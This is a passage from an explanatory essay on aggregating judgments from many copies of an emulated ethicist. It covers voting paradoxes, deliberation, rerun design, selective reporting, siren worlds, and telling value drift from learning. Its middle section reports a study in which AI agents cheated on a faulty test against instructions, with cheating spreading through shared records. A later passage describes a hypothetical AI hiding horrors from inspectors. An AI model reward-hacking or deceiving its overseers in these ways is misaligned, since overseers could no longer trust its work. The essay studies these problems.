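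So far, *w* has been a number, so the copies' reports are easy to combine. If two copies report 0.4 and 0.6, then 0.5 is a sensible compromise. But if half of the copies report 0 and half report 1, the average is also 0.5, which can mislead because no copy believes it. The kind of average can matter too. The ordinary mean of the 2015 casino guesses was about ten times the true number, while the geometric mean was also poor but much closer.

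Principles are harder to combine. There is nothing halfway between "never create a person who will suffer terribly" and "create her if others benefit enough". The organisers could hold a majority vote on each principle, but the winning principles may contradict one another even if every copy is consistent. Suppose three copies consider these claims:

| Claim | First copy | Second copy | Third copy | Majority |
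|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a person whose life is barely worth living makes the world better | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| If so, a large enough number of such lives is better than a smaller number of excellent ones | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A large enough number of such lives is better than a smaller number of excellent ones | Yes | No | No | No |

A majority of the copies can accept two claims and reject a third that follows from them. The organisers could avoid this by asking the copies to vote on complete theories. But with three or more theories, a majority may prefer the first to the second, a majority the second to the third, and a majority the third to the first.

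Condorcet's theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer that does not depend on how the group reaches its decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is controversial whether moral questions have such answers. It adds that the theorem does not need moral facts to exist independently of people, because a standard that a society had constructed before the vote would be enough. If *w* has no correct value of either kind, agreement among the copies shows only what this ethicist tends to conclude. That might still interest someone who trusts her, but adding copies could not bring the result closer to a correct answer.

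### Should the copies talk to one another?

A vote can discard a good idea because too few copies had it. If three copies out of a hundred notice a flaw in an argument, the other ninety-seven outvote them, whereas in a discussion the three could point it out.

There is evidence that discussion can improve people's judgments. Fleischfresser, in *Crowds within crowds are wiser still*, describes Argentinian research in which small groups that deliberated were much more accurate than large crowds who guessed separately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Becker and colleagues, which found that social influence made people's answers more accurate and less polarised, even when the people had political biases.

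These groups consisted of different people, who had different things to tell one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that groups without diversity gain little from deliberating, because their members know similar things and reason in similar ways. Two copies who have spent the week on the same file would have little to discuss beyond each other's slips. If they had read different files, they could exchange what they had learned.

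Discussion also destroys any independence the copies had, and it can spread bad ideas as well as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to cheat, for example by writing code that just returned the answer the test expected, and to report any problem they could not complete.

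In most of the experiments, every agent ran the same model, so the agents were much like copies. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

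Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Over the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone does not prove that the neighbours caused the cheating, but the other experiments, which changed only what an agent could see, support that explanation.

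An organiser who counted cheats at the end might have thought that many agents had found the same solution independently, when most had probably taken it from a neighbour. The same could happen with copies of the ethicist. If one copy finds a way round the repugnant conclusion and tells the others, eighty copies may soon endorse it. Their endorsement is some evidence for the argument if each has checked it, but they did not each discover it independently.

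Some of Vaid's other results suggest how to limit the damage. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated when it labelled the cheat as accepted. The organisers should therefore let copies raise objections before announcing which answer is ahead.

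Fresh starts also reduced cheating. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is more encouraging for resets than the investment test by Menon and colleagues, in which some models drifted after inheriting the full record of an earlier run. Notes may leave out much of what leads agents to repeat the behavior in a record.

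All of this evidence comes from programming tasks that could be solved only by cheating, so it may exaggerate how easily a copy would adopt a bad moral argument. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Some people may be as hard to influence, but if the ethicist is not, her copies won't be either.

### Separate answers first, then discussion

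*AGI and Lock-in* proposes both a vote among independent judges and a discussion among differently briefed copies. The organisers can have the benefits of both if they collect the independent judgements first. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) used this order in an experiment on evaluating papers. It collected 18 independent ratings of each paper, then six more from groups of three that had to reach a consensus. Keeping both sets of ratings made it possible to compare each group's consensus with the average of its members' earlier ratings.

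The organisers might start 99 copies of the ethicist, each with different random numbers and different examples at the top of the file. Each copy works alone for a week and writes down her estimate of *w*, her reasons, and the step she is least sure of. The organisers store these answers where no copy can see or change them. They then put the copies into groups of three and ask them to exchange arguments before revealing their estimates. Nobody learns how the other groups are doing. Afterwards each copy gives a second answer in private and names the argument, if any, that changed her mind.

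Suppose 90 copies put *w* above one half in the first round, while nine put it below because they found an objection that the others missed. Each of the nine joins a different group, so 18 other copies hear the objection. After the discussion, 16 of those 18 move below one half, and no copy in the other groups changes her answer. The totals are now 74 above and 25 below.

In both rounds a majority vote puts *w* above one half. But comparing the two rounds shows that almost every copy that heard the objection accepted it, and that most of the majority never heard it. The organisers would have missed this if they had kept only the final totals. Letting all 99 copies talk from the start might have produced unanimous agreement, with no way to tell how many had found the objection for themselves.

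The organisers still should not count the 16 changes of mind as 16 new votes, because the objection may be sound or it may merely appeal to this particular ethicist. They could give it to fresh copies without mentioning who raised it or how many had accepted it. If those copies accepted it too, this would rule out pressure from colleagues, but not a weakness that all the copies share. To test for that, the organisers would need to show the objection to someone who is not a copy of the ethicist.

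## What can varied reruns show about chance?

The 99 copies in the last example differed both in their random numbers and in the examples at the top of their files. If their first estimates of *w* had ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, the organisers could not have told which of the two differences caused the spread. They can separate such effects by planning reruns in which they change one condition and keep the rest the same, or change several in a pattern that lets them work out the effect of each.

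### What the organisers could change

The organisers would first need to know how much the ethicist's answer varies when only the random numbers differ. If two such runs typically end 0.1 apart, a gap of 0.1 between two runs with different reading orders is very weak evidence that reading order affected the answer.

| Condition | How the organisers could change it | What a consistent difference in *w* would suggest |
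|---|---|---|
| Order of arguments | Rearrange the reading list | What she reads early affects how she takes the rest |
| Teacher or summary | Have someone else write the briefing | She is picking up the writer's emphasis |
| Companions | Give her other colleagues, or none | She is responding to particular people |
| Mood | Let her sleep badly before she starts | How good she thinks a life is depends on how she feels |
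| Session length | Stop her after ten, forty or 160 hours | Her early conclusion does not last |
| Saved state | Start from records made on other days | Her answer depends on when they saved her |

The order of arguments is easy to change, but five arguments can come in 120 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. With five arguments, the organisers could write one list and rotate it, so that each argument comes first in one version, second in another, and so on. This would show whether the opening argument matters, but it would mostly miss any effect of reading one argument straight after another, because rotated lists keep nearly the same neighbours. Ten suitably chosen lists are enough to also make each argument come straight after every other equally often.

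Other comparisons are harder to interpret. If her answer changes between the tenth hour and the 160th, she may have thought further or drifted. Two saved states from different weeks differ in mood, recent reading and everything else that happened to her in between, so a difference between their answers shows that the timing matters but not why.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

Sociologists have run groups of people in parallel from the same starting point, though nobody has rerun a person. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds"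 and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero.

The researchers did this twice, with eight such worlds each time. The songs appeared in a grid in random order in the first experiment, and in a list with the most downloaded at the top in the second, which made their popularity much harder to ignore.

The charts differed between worlds. The song "Lockdown" by 52Metro finished first in one world and 40th in another, according to Bit by Bit's *Create zero variable cost data*, Salganik's own account of the project. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

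To measure this, Salganik and colleagues took each song's share of all downloads and averaged the difference between every pair of worlds. These differences were larger than those between random halves of the group that saw no download counts, and larger still with the ranked list. The ranked list also widened the gap between hits and flops within each world. Someone who saw only one world would therefore have found a clear favourite and could easily have thought of reasons for its success.

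Each world needed about 700 people and produced a single chart, so Bit by Bit counts it as one data point. A thousand copies of the ethicist who can all read one another's conclusions are also one data point. To find out whether the group would have reached a different conclusion, the organisers would do better to split it into ten isolated groups of a hundred.

In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the songs' true popularity to see whether the false rankings would become real. For most songs, the false popularity did become real over time. Organisers could run a similar test if they were willing to deceive her. They would tell some copies, falsely, that most of their predecessors had put *w* near 0. If those copies then also put *w* near 0, the tally would be influencing them more than the arguments.

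### Which party takes which side

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used parallel worlds to study political opinion. They recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments, each with ten worlds. Participants said whether they agreed with statements on 20 issues that might become controversial, such as robot lawyers or genetic information. The researchers had pretested the statements to find ones on which neither party had much of a position.

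In eight of the ten worlds, each statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely to agree with it, and in red if Republicans had. In the other two, people answered without this information. In the first experiment, which had 2,271 participants, the colours more than doubled the gap between the parties. But on 13 issues, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. Across all pairs of the eight worlds, the sides were reversed 49% of the time, about as often as if a coin toss had decided them for each issue in each world.

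Much of the outcome depended on who answered first. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. Leaving the next ninety people out of the later group hardly changed the correlation.

In the second experiment, participants could win $100 by predicting which party would favour each statement. After seeing the colour, they chose an explanation for the party's position, made their prediction, and then gave their own opinion. Macy and colleagues had expected the prize to strengthen the influence of earlier answers, but it seemed to weaken that influence. People made 38% of their predictions against the trend. The opinions of people who saw no colours now predicted the final sides better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten answers did (0.42). The researchers think that choosing an explanation made people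 consider the statement itself. The organisers could likewise ask each copy to write out the case for and against an argument after she reads her predecessor's verdict and before she gives her own.

A chance lead may also fade. According to Macy and colleagues, a later analysis by Arnout van de Rijt found that the music charts had been converging on the choices of people who saw no download counts. Their own experiments showed no such trend, though they could not rule it out over a longer run. They attributed the difference to the information people received. In the music experiments, every download of an unpopular song moved it up a little for the next visitor. In their own experiments, the colours showed only which party was ahead, so one unusual answer rarely changed what the next person saw.

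An emulated ethicist's handover notes can record a tally or only a verdict. If she writes that she accepted an argument in six of ten sessions, the next session's result will change the record slightly, whether she accepts the argument or rejects it. If she writes only that the argument succeeds, she will have no way to tell in later sessions that the result was close.

Neither experiment involved deliberation. Participants could not talk to one another, and nobody gave a reason for liking a song or agreeing with a statement. Both teams also chose material that people had little basis for judging, which gives chance more influence. The ethicist, by contrast, already has opinions and would read arguments that she could check. But Macy and colleagues suspected that conversation would have made social influence stronger, so discussion may not remove this kind of chance.

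### Parallel juries

Citizens' juries are closer to the ethicist's work, because their members spend days hearing evidence and arguing about it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries held in England in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each lasted five days and had 18 members chosen to match the adult population. Both juries heard the same presentations, used the same materials and had the same two facilitators.

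The jurors had to choose between three AI systems for each of four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, recruiting staff and a decision in criminal justice. The most accurate system gave no explanation of its decisions, the least accurate gave a full one, and the third was in between. The two juries voted similarly on every use except recruitment, where the Manchester jury gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the one in between.

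Randomly dividing the same 36 recruitment votes into two groups would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. The juries held four votes, any of which could have shown such a gap, so this is only moderate evidence that the two discussions went different ways. The juries also had different members, and the Coventry group might have preferred the middle option before anyone spoke. With emulated minds, the organisers could rule that out by putting copies of the same minds in both groups.

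Larger assemblies have disagreed more, but they worked under less similar conditions and were not reruns of one another. *Citizens' Assemblies and Policy Reform in New Zealand* (Hayward, 2013) compares three assemblies that considered how their country or province should elect its politicians. British Columbia's 160 members recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates. Ontario's 103 members chose a mixed system that combines local seats with party lists. The 143 Dutch members chose to keep their existing proportional system, with some changes. Hayward attributes the different choices to differences between the communities. The Dutch also started from a different electoral system than the two Canadian provinces.

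But British Columbia's assembly at first leaned towards the mixed system, the type Ontario later chose, and changed its preference while deliberating. Researchers who studied the assemblies thought the members had good reasons to reconsider. Only a second assembly in British Columbia could have shown whether other members, hearing the same evidence, would have changed their minds too.

In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) had the same online juries decide similar cases, giving the members new pseudonyms each time so that they did not realise they had deliberated together before. The study had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that chance remarks early in a discussion would lead to different decisions.

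This is the most encouraging result for organisers who hope a repeated deliberation would reach the same conclusion. The study resembles a reset more than the others do, although the members could still remember the earlier case. But Hu and colleagues found that part of the consistency arose because discussion reinforced whatever view most members held at the start. A group of the ethicist's copies could give the same answer in every rerun for this reason, and the organisers would learn little more than what most copies thought before deliberating.

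*Inside the Jury*, a 1983 book by three social scientists, describes a simple way to give every group the same start. According to Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, the researchers taped a re-enacted murder trial and showed it to 69 mock juries, changing only whether all twelve jurors, ten or eight had to agree. Each juror wrote down a verdict before the discussion, so the researchers could compare it with the jury's decision. Saltzburg stresses that the results must be read in light of that one trial. Similarly, reruns about *w* could show that the ethicist's view of *w* is stable but would reveal little about how stable her views on other questions are.

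Verdicts can also make groups seem further apart than they are. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, two small mock juries convicted the defendant and two acquitted her, yet all but three of the jurors believed she was guilty. Several of those who acquitted her thought the evidence fell short of what the law required. If the ethicist reported only whether *w* was above one half, copies with estimates of 0.49 and 0.51 would seem to disagree. The organisers should therefore also record each copy's estimate and reasons.

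### Four saved states and five reading orders

Once the organisers have chosen what to vary, they must decide how many versions of each condition to use. For example, they might save the ethicist on four different mornings, write five reading orders, and run each of the twenty combinations ten times with different random numbers. If each run lasts forty hours for the ethicist, the 200 runs would take eight hours one after another at a thousand times human speed.

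To avoid small decimals, let *w* run from 0 to 100 here. Suppose that a single run's answer has a variance of 100, so that it typically misses the long-run average by about 10 points. Of this variance, 60 comes from the saved state, 25 from the reading order and 15 from leftover chance. The average of all 200 runs then has a variance of

60/4 + 25/5 + 15/200 = 15 + 5 + 0.075, or about 20.

The divisors differ because leftover chance varies separately in each of the 200 runs, but the runs share only five reading orders and four saved states. If she was gloomy on one of the four mornings, all fifty runs from that morning start with her gloomy. Running each combination a hundred times instead of ten would reduce the last term to 0.0075 but leave the total at about 20.

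| Saved states | Reading orders | Repeats of each combination | Total runs | Variance of the average | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 200 | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 1 | 200 | 15.6 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 200 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 200 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

Spreading the same 200 runs across twenty saved states and ten orders would nearly halve the typical error, while the extra 1,800 repeats barely reduce it. An organiser who treated the original 200 runs as independent would divide 100 by 200, take the square root and expect an error of 0.7 points, about a sixth of the true figure.

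These calculations assume that each saved state and each order was picked at random from all those the organisers might have used. If the organisers care only about those four mornings, the saved state adds no error to the average, but the result then applies only to those mornings. The calculations also assume that the effects of saved state and order simply add together. If reading about the suffering child first matters only when she is tired, that adds another source of variance, which the organisers would divide by twenty, the number of combinations. Finally, the leftover chance in one run must be unrelated to that in another, which would not hold if the copies talked to each other.

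In practice, the organisers would have to estimate the 60, the 25 and the 15 from the runs themselves. They could estimate the leftover chance quite accurately from repeats of the same combination, since they would have 180 spare repeats. They could estimate the effect of order by comparing the averages for the five orders. The effect of the saved state is the largest in this example but also the hardest to measure, because there are only four mornings to compare. If her answers follow a bell curve, an estimate of 60 from four states is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 19 to more than 800, so the organisers would know that the day mattered but have only a rough idea of how much.

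Even an exact estimate would cover only differences among her own mornings. A belief she held every morning would not show up in the variance, and neither would any error that copies share.

### Picking the run that came out right

The ability to rerun a deliberation also lets the organisers choose among the results. Suppose one run in ten favours a particular conclusion. In thirty runs, the organisers would expect three that favour it, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96%. Thirty sessions of forty hours would take 72 minutes of calendar time, after which they could publish one careful and sincere essay and delete the rest. If only one run in a hundred favoured the conclusion, they would need 300 runs, taking twelve hours, for a 95% chance of at least one that did.

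A reader who knew that the organisers had chosen the essay from thirty runs would learn almost nothing from it. She might be unsure whether six runs in ten reach its conclusion or only one in ten. If the organisers had announced a single run beforehand, a favourable result would be six times as likely in the first case. With thirty runs to choose from, they would almost certainly have a favourable essay in the first case and would have one 96% of the time in the second, so its publication should raise her odds that the rate is six in ten by only about 4%.

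The organisers can skew the results without intending to deceive anyone. If the first run puts *w* near 0 and they think that is absurd, they may look for what went wrong, find that she slept badly on the second night, and run her again. When a run puts *w* at 0.6, which they find plausible, nobody checks how she slept. Each exclusion has a reason, but the organisers end up keeping the runs they already agreed with.

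They can also select the conditions instead of the results. Once they know that reading about the suffering child first tends to produce a high *w*, they can use that order every time and publish every run. All the essays would be genuine and would mostly agree.

### Searching for the most convincing essay

Organisers with no preferred answer might still want to publish the best essay out of a thousand. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong explains the danger of such a search in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*.

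Armstrong first imagines a malicious AI that is confined to designing possible future worlds, which people inspect and approve if they like them. The AI's best strategy is to design a "siren world", which seems irresistible to the inspectors but hides terrible suffering in places too complicated for them to check. Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. The siren world is still one of the possible worlds, so anyone who searched all of them for the most attractive could find it even with no AI trying to deceive them. The idea came partly from the unlimited search in Christiano's 2012 proposal.

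Good worlds might outnumber those with hidden horrors, since hiding things takes extra machinery. But Armstrong thinks a search for the most attractive world would also run into "marketing worlds", which have no hidden evil but in which everything serves to impress the inspector. People in a good world spend their time living well, not continually announcing that they are happy in case somebody is watching, so a world full of puppets that do announce it would score higher on any test of apparent happiness.

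Adding more tests would not solve this. If the inspectors start with a summary, then run an automatic check, then take a brief look themselves, the search will find whatever does best on all three. Armstrong relates this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

The ethicist's organisers could produce a million essays and rank them, so one reader's objection that nobody can search through possible universes would not apply to them. None of her copies would be trying to trick anyone, but a few essays would happen to contain a comparison or phrase that the organisers found unusually hard to resist, and ranking by persuasiveness would bring those essays to the top.

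A simple model shows the effect. Let an essay's appeal be the sum of its soundness and its style, which are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The most appealing of ten essays will on average be 0.5 above the mean in soundness and 4.4 above it in style. For the most appealing of a thousand, the figures are 1.0 and 9.2. In this model, choosing from more essays improves soundness a little, but most of the gain is in style. Armstrong's warning is stronger, since he expects that at the extremes the best way to seem good may rule out being good. That would happen if some rare essays were far more persuasive than a bell curve allows, at the expense of accuracy.

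Armstrong's remedy is to search less. People could pick at random among the worlds they judge acceptable, because siren and marketing worlds are rare and win only when people choose the highest-scoring world. A reader suggested an improvement, which is to examine worlds one at a time and take the first acceptable one. The search can also be too small, since a thousand random worlds would probably include no good ones. The ethicist's essays should be much better than random worlds, so a small search could be enough for her organisers. On her third day, she asked for a thousand replies to her five pages. If only one can go into the next session's notes, the organisers could write down in advance what an acceptable reply must contain, such as an answer to each listed objection, and use the first reply that qualifies.

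### Rules set before the first run

The organisers can prevent most selective reporting by fixing the number of runs and the decision rule before they start. For the 200 runs above, they might commit to reporting *w* as above one half only if the average is above one half for at least three of the four saved states and at least four of the five reading orders. Otherwise they would report that the answer depends on the conditions. They would also have to define a failed run in advance and have someone who has not seen the answer decide which runs fit the definition. A computer fault could count as a failure, but a bad night's sleep could count only if they had listed it beforehand.

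Macy and colleagues did part of this. They wrote their two hypotheses into a 2017 funding proposal before collecting any data. They also reported that the cash prize did not have the effect they expected, a result that other researchers might have left out.

Publishing every run lets others check that the organisers followed their rule. Outsiders also need some assurance that there were only 200 runs, because anyone who holds the file containing the saved state can start it in private. An independent custodian could keep the file and log each start. If each published essay were thirty pages long, few people would read all 6,000 pages, and most would turn to whichever essays others recommended. That would bring back the search for the most convincing essay. Giving each reader five essays chosen at random would avoid this.

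Fixed rules do not help if the conditions are biased from the start, so opponents should choose some of the conditions. People who expect a low *w* could write one of the summaries and two of the five reading orders, and people who expect a high *w* could do the same. van der Veer and colleagues used a milder safeguard. Three outsiders with no stake in the outcome reviewed all the scenarios, briefings and presentations for bias towards either accuracy or explanation, and the people who designed and ran the juries did not help analyse the jurors' reasons. Copies of the ethicist could also be the opponents. In *AGI and Lock-in*, some copies advise on how to inform others, and the organisers could give that job to the copies whose conclusions were in the minority.

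An opponent might use this power to sabotage the exercise, for instance by writing a summary so muddled that the results of runs based on it vary at random. The organisers could ask both sides to check each summary for errors before the first run, and could report the results for each side's conditions separately.

The custodian's log would have to begin on the day the organisers first save a copy of the ethicist. Otherwise they could watch fifty private runs, learn roughly what she concludes under each condition, and then announce a rule that would give them the answer they want.

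## When runs disagree, how can drift be told from learning?

Suppose the organisers keep to their rules and publish all 200 runs. In 120 of them the ethicist ends with *w* near 0.9, and in the other 80 near 0.2. The organisers would like to keep the runs in which she learned something and discard those in which she drifted. Drift is a change that her starting self would not accept as learning. If the organisers ask her starting self to judge the runs, she may mistake learning for corruption, because she lacks the knowledge her later selves gained from their reading.

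If organisers in 1750 had saved the mind of a kind, well-read plantation owner, and one of his copies had concluded after a month that slavery was a crime, the original would probably have suspected that somebody had tampered with the copy. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an account of one of Yudkowsky's proposals, suggests counting a moral change as progress if it comes from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. This rules out changes caused by exhaustion or a blow to the head, but not those caused by an obsession, which can easily begin with an argument.

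*AGI and Lock-in* gives three reasons to suspect that new information has made a mind drift and suggests a check for each. The paper is mainly about AI systems that serve an institution, but organisers could use the same checks on an emulation.

### Conflict with stated values

If the original values were stated clearly enough, any sensible listener could notice a later conclusion that contradicts them. Suppose the ethicist writes down ten commitments before her first session, including that nobody should live in agony to make others slightly more comfortable. If a run ends by recommending that some people live in agony for that purpose, the organisers need no training in philosophy to see the conflict.

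They would also get false alarms. The weighting rule she adopted on her second day contradicts the one she wrote on her first, but the organisers hired her to make this kind of correction.

A list also misses whatever she did not think to write down. Yudkowsky (2004) objects in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to giving an AI ten moral principles, because they would leave out most of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. The ethicist may have left out that she cares about particular people because it never occurred to her that she could stop. The meaning of a commitment can also change while its wording stays the same. All ten commitments would look intact even if "a good year" came to mean a year of intense pleasure, whether or not the person was glad to have lived it.

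### Rejection by a fresh copy

It is also a sign of drift if a less-informed copy, after hearing a short, faithful summary of her later self's reasoning, is confident that the later self has broken a rule she never wanted broken. To check for this, the organisers would start a copy of the ethicist from her original saved state, give her the summary and let her question her later self. *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests building limited AI systems to search for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed copy object.

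Suppose a later self has accepted the repugnant conclusion, so she now prefers an enormous population with lives barely worth living to ten billion people who live very well. The fresh copy is appalled by an accurate one-sentence summary of this view. But one sentence can't convey the six months of work in which the later self found that every alternative committed her to something she thought worse.

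An automatic search would produce more false alarms of this kind. If a fresh copy wrongly rejects one in a hundred accurate summaries and the search tries a thousand, the chance that she rejects at least one is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>), assuming the rejections are independent. The organisers would have to look at how many summaries she rejects and whether she still objects after an afternoon of questions.

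The check misses drift when the fresh copy finds the later self's arguments just as appealing. It can also miss a loss that no argument caused. If the later self has stopped picturing individual people, a summary of her reasoning may contain only valid steps, and the fresh copy will approve it. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that supervisors monitor parts of a mind for large changes without hearing the reasons for them. The organisers could test whether her simulated brain still responds to a stranger's face as it did on the first morning.

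### Dependence on irrelevant factors

A conclusion may also reflect drift if it depends on the order of the arguments, or on anything else about the process that the deliberators think should not matter. To check for this, the organisers can brief many copies differently and let them compare their views. Before any run begins, they should ask the ethicist which factors she considers irrelevant. If she lists reading order and choice of companions, and the split between 0.9 and 0.2 then follows reading order almost exactly, at least one of the two results is arbitrary by her own standards.

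This could still be a false alarm. Perhaps one reading order puts a difficult paper before the chapter that explains it, and the copies given that order misunderstood the paper. If the two groups agree after another week with the full list, their disagreement came from how they were taught.

Companions are harder to deal with. Suppose the copies who met the emulated man who was created the year before give a higher *w* than the copies who did not meet him. They say they were wrong to call companions irrelevant, because he showed them something they could not have learned from a book. The other copies stand by the original list. Each group's view about what is irrelevant supports its own conclusion, so the organisers cannot settle the dispute by asking either group.

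The check misses any drift that happens in every run, as the effects of long solitude might.

### What happens if the organisers discard every suspicious run

Suppose the ethicist changes her mind in 100 runs, 10 through drift and 90 through learning, and the three checks together flag 80% of the drift runs and 30% of the learning runs. The organisers would then have 35 flagged runs, of which 8 were drift. Discarding all 35 would reduce the share of drift from 10% to about 3%, but they would lose 27 runs in which she had learned something.

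Those 27 would not be a random sample of what she learned. Small corrections rarely shock a fresh copy or contradict a written commitment, so the organisers would mostly keep those and lose the surprising discoveries. *AGI and Lock-in* lists signs of doubt about the original principles as a further warning. That makes sense for a police force, but doubting her principles is part of a moral philosopher's job. Such warnings are therefore a better reason to investigate a run than to delete it.

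### Spread, muddle and distance

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is about an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky expected that this would not always give a clear answer and named three ways it could fail.

Spread means that a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. For example, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

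The split between 0.2 and 0.9 is an example of spread. The ethicist would be muddled if, within a single run, she regretted whichever policy the government chose, saying it should have helped the living if it created a million people, and that it should have created them if it helped the living. Averaging her answers would hide both the spread and the muddle. Distance makes a fresh copy an unreliable judge, because the later self who accepts the repugnant conclusion may be right but too far from the copy's views to explain herself in an afternoon.

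Yudkowsky wanted disagreement to limit what the AI did. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would need less agreement than bringing it about, and the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose, for example, that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the spread and muddle became too great, the AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way.

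Runs can disagree about *w* and still agree about what to do, which helps the organisers. In the original example, creating the million people only requires a *w* above one eighth. Copies that put *w* at 0.2 and copies that put it at 0.9 would both create them, so the government could go ahead without settling which value is right.

But caution about saying "yes" favors one side here. Creating people requires action, so a government that needs broad agreement before it acts will behave as if *w* were low for as long as the disagreement lasts.

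Yudkowsky revised the rules within two days of writing them. He worried that a demand for compromise would be almost impossible to remove later, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He came to see the rules as suggestions for a pleasant world, which belonged in the AI's starting design only if they left room for large improvements.

Arbital keeps the idea of acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If nearly everyone would object to being killed but people would differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. If the method finds no agreement anywhere, its designers have probably defined it badly. But they should not keep redefining it until the result looks right, because the version that passes may just be the first whose flaws don't show in the result.

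### Which later self has authority?

So far, the organisers have assumed that some ideal deliberation would give the right answer and that drift is a departure from it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that such an ideal always exists. He questions the popular view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of her, with full information and time to reflect, would value it. He had been inclined to accept this view.

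It would be easy to idealise a robot that has "maximise paperclips" written in one part of its program, because its designers could give it more knowledge and check that this line stayed the same. Humans have no such line. The idealisation is supposed to produce their definite values, so nobody can use those values to check whether it has gone wrong.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. After reading it, she would say it had shown her a better way to live, but now she regards it as brainwashing. "Full information" would presumably include the novel, but it is unclear whether her egoist self has any authority over her.

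Someone deciding which kinds of reflection to trust could rely on her present attitudes, but those may conflict, and she might want to revise them too. She could leave the choice to her idealised self, but she would first have to say which idealised self she meant. It is not enough that a process produces someone who approves of it, since a good brainwasher could arrange that. Reflection also has no natural stopping point. If ten copies thinking for a thousand years is a good process, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years seems better.

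Carlsmith concludes that a person has to make some of these choices herself, and that her possible later selves are advisers she may decide to trust. On this view, the ethicist's organisers could not hand the whole decision to a procedure, because writing the procedure would already involve making a moral choice.

He allows that all reasonable forms of reflection might reach the same conclusions. He also thinks vagueness may be tolerable. For example, none of his plausible later selves would devote their resources to eating bricks, and he can learn from that even if they disagree about much else.

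A more practical reply is to proceed in small steps, each endorsed by the self before it. The ethicist might first get enough sleep, then correct her factual mistakes, then talk to people affected by the question. She only needs to know that each new self is better placed than the previous one to choose the next step, not where the process ends. Carlsmith agreed that this was reasonable. The person who suggested it expected it to become less useful once the first few steps had fixed the obvious problems, because it would then be hard to decide which changes were improvements.

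Small steps can add up, so every tenth step or so the organisers could also return to the original saved state and explain the whole path to her. If she objected, they would not automatically have to go back, but they would know where the later selves could no longer justify themselves to her.

### If there are moral facts, and if there are not

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes moral realism as the view that some moral judgements are true independently of anyone's attitudes or practices. If *w* has a true value in this sense, the copies at 0.2 and those at 0.9 cannot both be right. At most 60% of the runs are close to the truth, and possibly none are. Some realists also hold that rational people who knew the relevant non-moral facts would agree, so they would expect further argument to close the gap, at least in principle.

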